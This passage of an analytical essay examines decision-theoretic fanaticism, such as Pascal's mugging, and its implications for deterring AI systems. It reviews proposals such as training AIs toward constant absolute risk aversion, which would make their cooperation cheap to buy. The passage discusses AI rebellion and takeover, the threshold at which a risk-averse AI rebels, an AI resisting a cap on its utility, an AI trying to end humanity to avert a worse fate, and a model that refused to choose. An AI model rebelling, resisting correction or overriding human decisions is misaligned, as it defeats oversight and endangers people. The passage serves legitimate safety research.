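The argument also works for losses. If ten years of pain is always worse than one year, even at 99.9% of the probability, then a tiny chance of an astronomically long torment is worse than a certain year of pain. An agent that accepted both versions of the argument would be tempted by very unlikely gains and restrained by very unlikely retaliation. An agent could also accept only one version, since the first premise might seem right about gains but wrong about losses.

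### Wilkinson's Egyptology argument

Wilkinson's argument begins with background uncertainty, which Tarsney also uses. Suppose an agent cares about all the value there has ever been, including the lives of the ancient Egyptians, and is very unsure how much that is. As the Laplace example showed, enough uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure thing. This holds for any probability above zero, provided that the uncertainty is wide enough and the prize is even larger.

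An agent that isn't fanatical would refuse some of these gambles if it knew the background exactly, but should accept them while it is uncertain. Its decision then depends on how much it knows about ancient Egypt, which its choice can't affect. It should also accept a gamble that it knows it would refuse if it learned the truth, whatever the truth was. The agent can avoid both problems by making the same choice with and without the uncertainty, but then it has to accept every such gamble, which is fanaticism.

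Russell objects that fanatics can't fully satisfy these principles either. The first is a form of separability, which conflicts with stochastic dominance in his example of the three lotteries. The second is a reflection principle, which the fanatic violates by paying a mugger not to toss his coins again. Russell accepts that the arguments can still work if their principles cover only simple gambles, which have finitely many possible outcomes. An attack with one enormous gain and one enormous loss is a simple gamble, so his objection gives such an attacker little reason to change, though it matters more to an agent that considers infinitely many possible outcomes.

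Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a position between the two. He argues that nobody can refuse every tiny chance of a vast good without giving up at least one of three plausible principles: preferences never run in a circle, they satisfy a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse. But an argument for fanaticism needs premises that are more contentious than these. Tarsney therefore suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences. An agent with such preferences prefers neither the long shot nor the sure thing, and does not consider them equally good.

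This would make deterrence harder in one respect. A small penalty on one of two exactly equal options makes the other better, but if the options are incomparable, a small penalty usually leaves them incomparable, and the agent may still permissibly attack.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The simplest remedy is to treat very small chances as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets it at about one in two quadrillion. Nicholas Smith (2014) argues that a rational agent may ignore tiny chances but doesn't have to.

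If the chances of the extreme gain and the extreme loss both fall below the threshold, the agent ignores both, and deterrence depends on the ordinary costs and benefits of attacking. But the threshold may exclude only one of them. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million, and an attack carries a two-in-a-million chance of a gain of 10³⁰ and a one-in-ten-million chance of a loss of 10³³. The expected loss is 50 times the expected gain, so the agent would refrain if it counted both. Because the threshold makes it ignore the loss but not the gain, it attacks.

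The agent is also still as fanatical as before about chances above the threshold. A deterrer would have to push the attacker's chance of success below the threshold while keeping the chance of retaliation above it. This might be feasible with Buffon's threshold, but if the threshold is one in two quadrillion, no deterrer could show that its defences fail less often than that.

An agent that ignores small probabilities can also miss the risk of repeated attacks. Suppose each raid on a neighbour carries a one-in-two-million chance of total war. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million will disregard this risk every time, although after a million raids the chance of at least one total war is about 39%. It could avoid the mistake by evaluating the whole campaign as a single choice, but then its decision depends on how it groups its actions. Hiller and Hasan's mugger did something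 similar when he divided one likely blow into a quadrillion unlikely ones.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses a version of discounting in which the agent ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. This avoids the problem of division, because the total probability of the bad outcomes stays the same however finely somebody divides them. This version treats gains and losses alike, but an agent that applies it to each raid separately will still drift into war.

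An agent that ignores outcomes below a probability threshold can still be influenced by small changes to moderate probabilities. A government could still attack a rival's laboratory to make nuclear war very slightly less likely.

### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

In the unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Patrick Kaczmarek argues that a probability threshold puts the cutoff in the wrong place. He compares two offers that each cost pocket change and, he stipulates, have the same expected value. In one, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's.

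He distinguishes them by how much the agent would have to revise its understanding of the world if the good outcome happened. Snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit what we know about weather, while a working spell would show that our physics is badly wrong.

Kaczmarek's first version of the rule lets an agent ignore any outcome far enough from its best model of the world. This fails when the agent is torn between models. Suppose a device will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and the agent thinks the two theories equally likely. The catastrophe is far-fetched on the second theory, but the agent obviously shouldn't switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if it happens solely in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together have a tiny probability. A rational agent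 may ignore outlandish outcomes.

This lets an attacker ignore the strangest possibilities in both tails, such as hidden observers who punish aggressors and a prize that depends on wormholes. But missiles on a submarine are an ordinary part of the world, so the attacker must count retaliation however unlikely it is. For the same reason, it must count a one-in-a-billion chance that every guard falls asleep, and it is still tempted to attack if that would be enough to win a vast but physically possible prize.

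Deterrence then depends on threats that are consistent with what the target believes about the world, and a third party can't override them by claiming larger stakes. Kaczmarek points out that a mugger who keeps raising the reward must eventually claim powers that nobody could realistically have, and the agent may then ignore the offer. An agent that follows the rule can still be cheated in ordinary ways, since the warlord could be lying about the medicine.

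The rule has weaknesses as a safeguard. It permits an agent to ignore outlandish possibilities but doesn't require it to, and Kaczmarek leans towards letting people gamble on them. It also still depends on a threshold, though one for models rather than outcomes. An AI that knew more physics than its makers might take seriously a model they would dismiss, so they couldn't easily predict what it would ignore.

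### Putting limits on utility

Bounded utility has better support from formal decision theory than either kind of discounting. Leonard Savage's axioms are among the standard foundations for maximising expected utility, and Peter Fishburn showed that they imply that utility is bounded. De Blanc's results on undefined expected utilities also support bounding utility. But an agent with bounded utility is timid, and its choices depend on background facts in a way that Wilkinson finds absurd.

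A ceiling on an agent's utility stops tiny chances of ever larger prizes from tempting it. A floor likewise stops tiny chances of ever larger losses from deterring it, so an agent with both has to be deterred by punishments that are reasonably likely. These can still be very effective if the floor is far below the agent's present position.

The limit must also be low enough to deter the agent. If an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of success and an ordinary loss of 10 units, the agent refrains only if the most it could gain is less than 10 million units. A limit of 10³⁰ units would remove fanaticism in the decision theorist's sense, but would still allow gains large enough to make the attack worthwhile.

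An agent with unbounded utility would probably resist having it capped, because by its present standards a cap would eliminate nearly all the value it might gain. Designers should therefore set any cap before the agent has settled preferences to protect.

### Training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers train AIs to approximate constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over resources, while still hoping to give them good goals. If the goals turned out badly, the ceiling on the AIs' utility would mean that a small amount of resources could secure their cooperation, whereas an AI with utility linear in resources might demand half the universe.

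The central example uses u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars. An AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, worth some enormous sum W, and gets $0 if it fails. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it x dollars with a probability of 51%, and otherwise gets $0. Then:

- expected utility of rebelling = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.01W)), which is always below 0.5
- expected utility of cooperating = 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

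Cooperation is at least as good for any W if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) ≥ 0.5. This simplifies to e^(−0.01x) ≤ 1/51, so x must be at least 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if rebellion succeeds with probability p and people pay with probability r, the payment must be at least

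**(1/α) × ln(r / (r − p))**

The table applies this formula with α = 0.01.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds, p | Chance of being paid, r | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 51% | Far less than a cent |
| 50% | 95% | $75 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 94% | 95% | $456 |
| 96% | 95% | No payment is enough |

The first row shows the remedy's effect when the AI has only a small chance of success. The CARA AI gives up that chance for a fraction of a cent. With the same odds and the same doubts about whether it would be paid, a resource-linear AI would want about two billionths of the universe, or 20 trillion stars if there are 10²² of them.

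The exact value of α matters little for safety. With α = 0.000001, the payment in the third row is about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable if the AI did very valuable work. But a high α can make an AI too cautious to cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that can either steal $10 with 99% probability or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at α = 0.01, but would steal if α were above about 0.072.

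An AI might also try to reason its way out of such a peculiar attitude to risk. A familiar argument is that a gamble too risky to take once can be worth taking many times. Suppose an agent with no other wealth has a utility equal to the square root of its dollars. It prefers $40 to a coin toss for $100, but prefers 100 such tosses to $4,000, because the wins and losses average out. This argument fails for a CARA agent. With α = 0.01, it values one toss at about $38 and 100 independent tosses at 100 times as much, about $3,800, so it takes the sure money in both cases. Its preferences also satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which protects it from the usual schemes for extracting money from inconsistent agents. *Risk-Averse AIs* concludes that CARA is plausibly stable under reflection. Very wide background uncertainty is still a problem, because it can give every option an expected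 utility of minus infinity.

### What the training would leave unsolved

The last row of the table shows the proposal's most obvious limit. An AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid will rebel, however risk-averse it is. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and focuses on earlier, weaker AIs, which might expect tests and monitoring and so seriously doubt that a rebellion would succeed. People could pay these AIs to reveal their true goals or to help make their successors safe.

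Paying a single AI that keeps growing stronger may only delay its attempt to rebel. If its chance of success rises from 50% to 94% while its trust in being paid stays at 95%, the price of its cooperation rises from $75 to $456, which is still trivial. If its chance of success reaches 96%, it rebels, even though its preferences haven't changed. Its developers could learn very little from a history of cheap cooperation about how close it was to that point.

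CARA also leaves an AI fanatical about small probabilities of huge losses if the AI could end up below zero. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is told to do something that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. The AI might refuse, or might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

Paying the AI can reduce this danger if the AI can use its wages to soften a catastrophe, as in the red-paperclip cases. If it expects to receive and spend its wages in 90% of the worlds where the catastrophe happens, it will tolerate instructions that make the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would need to expect to receive and spend them in 99.9% of those worlds. A thousandfold increase is plausible when the initial risk is tiny, so *Risk-Averse AIs*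 advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

Training an AI to be a CARA agent has one advantage over most attempts to shape an AI's goals, which is that developers can calculate exactly which gamble such an agent would choose, even without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has. In one method, they would offer the AI small real lotteries, reward it for choosing as a CARA agent would, and let it spend its winnings. But they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to hope that caution learned with small sums carries over to enormous stakes.

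### Whether caution learned at low stakes carries over

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Such sums mean nothing in today's economy, so the test questions included an instruction to treat them as a correspondingly large quantity of resources. Each question offered a choice between a "Cooperate" option, with a fairly high probability of a moderate payoff, and a riskier option, with a lower probability of a far larger one.

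| Method | What it does | Share choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | About 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked answers that follow CARA | About 70% |
| Tie training | As above, but some questions have two or three equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
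| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a model to score other models' reasoning, and it rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. But judging an answer is easier than producing one, and they conclude that the learned caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

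A rate of 70% is a large improvement on 2%, but a deterrer needs the AI to refrain every time. If an AI had ten opportunities to rebel and an independent 70% chance of refraining each time, it would refrain all ten times with a probability of less than 3%.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse AI and trained four newer models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as though they always had such a description in front of them. The training contained no multiple-choice gambles with stated odds, yet the models' results on such gambles were competitive with those of models trained on them directly.

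The two approaches differed more when the researchers changed the format of the test, for instance by placing the decision inside a longer task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original gambles. The models trained on gambles had apparently learned, in part, how to answer a certain kind of question, because they often staked their whole budget on the gamble when there was no menu of options. On the Gemma models, however, training on the gambles did as well as character training or better.

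One side effect was that the larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles whenever the choice was close. Another was that all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This might make an AI less interested in a distant conquest, but it might equally make it less motivated by wages that people promise to pay later.

These experiments are better evidence about how models respond to enormous prizes than about how they respond to tiny chances. In the sample question that Dhoot and colleagues print, the risky option has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of wiping out the AI's savings, while the safer one has a 14% chance of wiping them out. A model could learn to avoid the larger risk of ruin and still be drawn to a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a universe when it had nothing to lose.

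### How current language models treat risk

Some training already makes models more cautious without aiming to. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its willingness to take risks. Models' attitudes to risk may also be fairly stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models' choices in tasks as different as flying a drone through uncertain wind and managing investments, and reports that some models have stable risk profiles.

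The newest models are mostly moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment, and found the payment at which each model was indifferent. It rose from 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. They attribute the change to newer models' tendency to calculate expected values, which GPT-5.6 Sol often did even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, while Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably move them towards risk neutrality.

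Calculating expected values over even bets is sensible and doesn't make a model fanatical. But a model that applied the same method to the resources of the universe would behave like the resource-linear agent, which is so hard to deter. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they name very unlikely but extreme payoffs as a subject for further study.

The closest existing test uses the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. The game's expected value is infinite because each possible n adds one dollar, but people will pay only a small amount to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 language models on the game, and most also made low, finite bids.

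These low bids suggest that the models aren't fanatical, but they don't establish it. The study raises the question of whether such answers reflect human-like reasoning or only match what that reasoning would produce. The game is famous, so models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data. A risk-neutral player would also bid low if it doubted that anyone could pay the larger prizes. If the most the bank could pay were 2⁴⁰ dollars, about a trillion, the game would be worth only $41. A model could bid $20 for that reason and still stake everything on a prize it believed would be paid.
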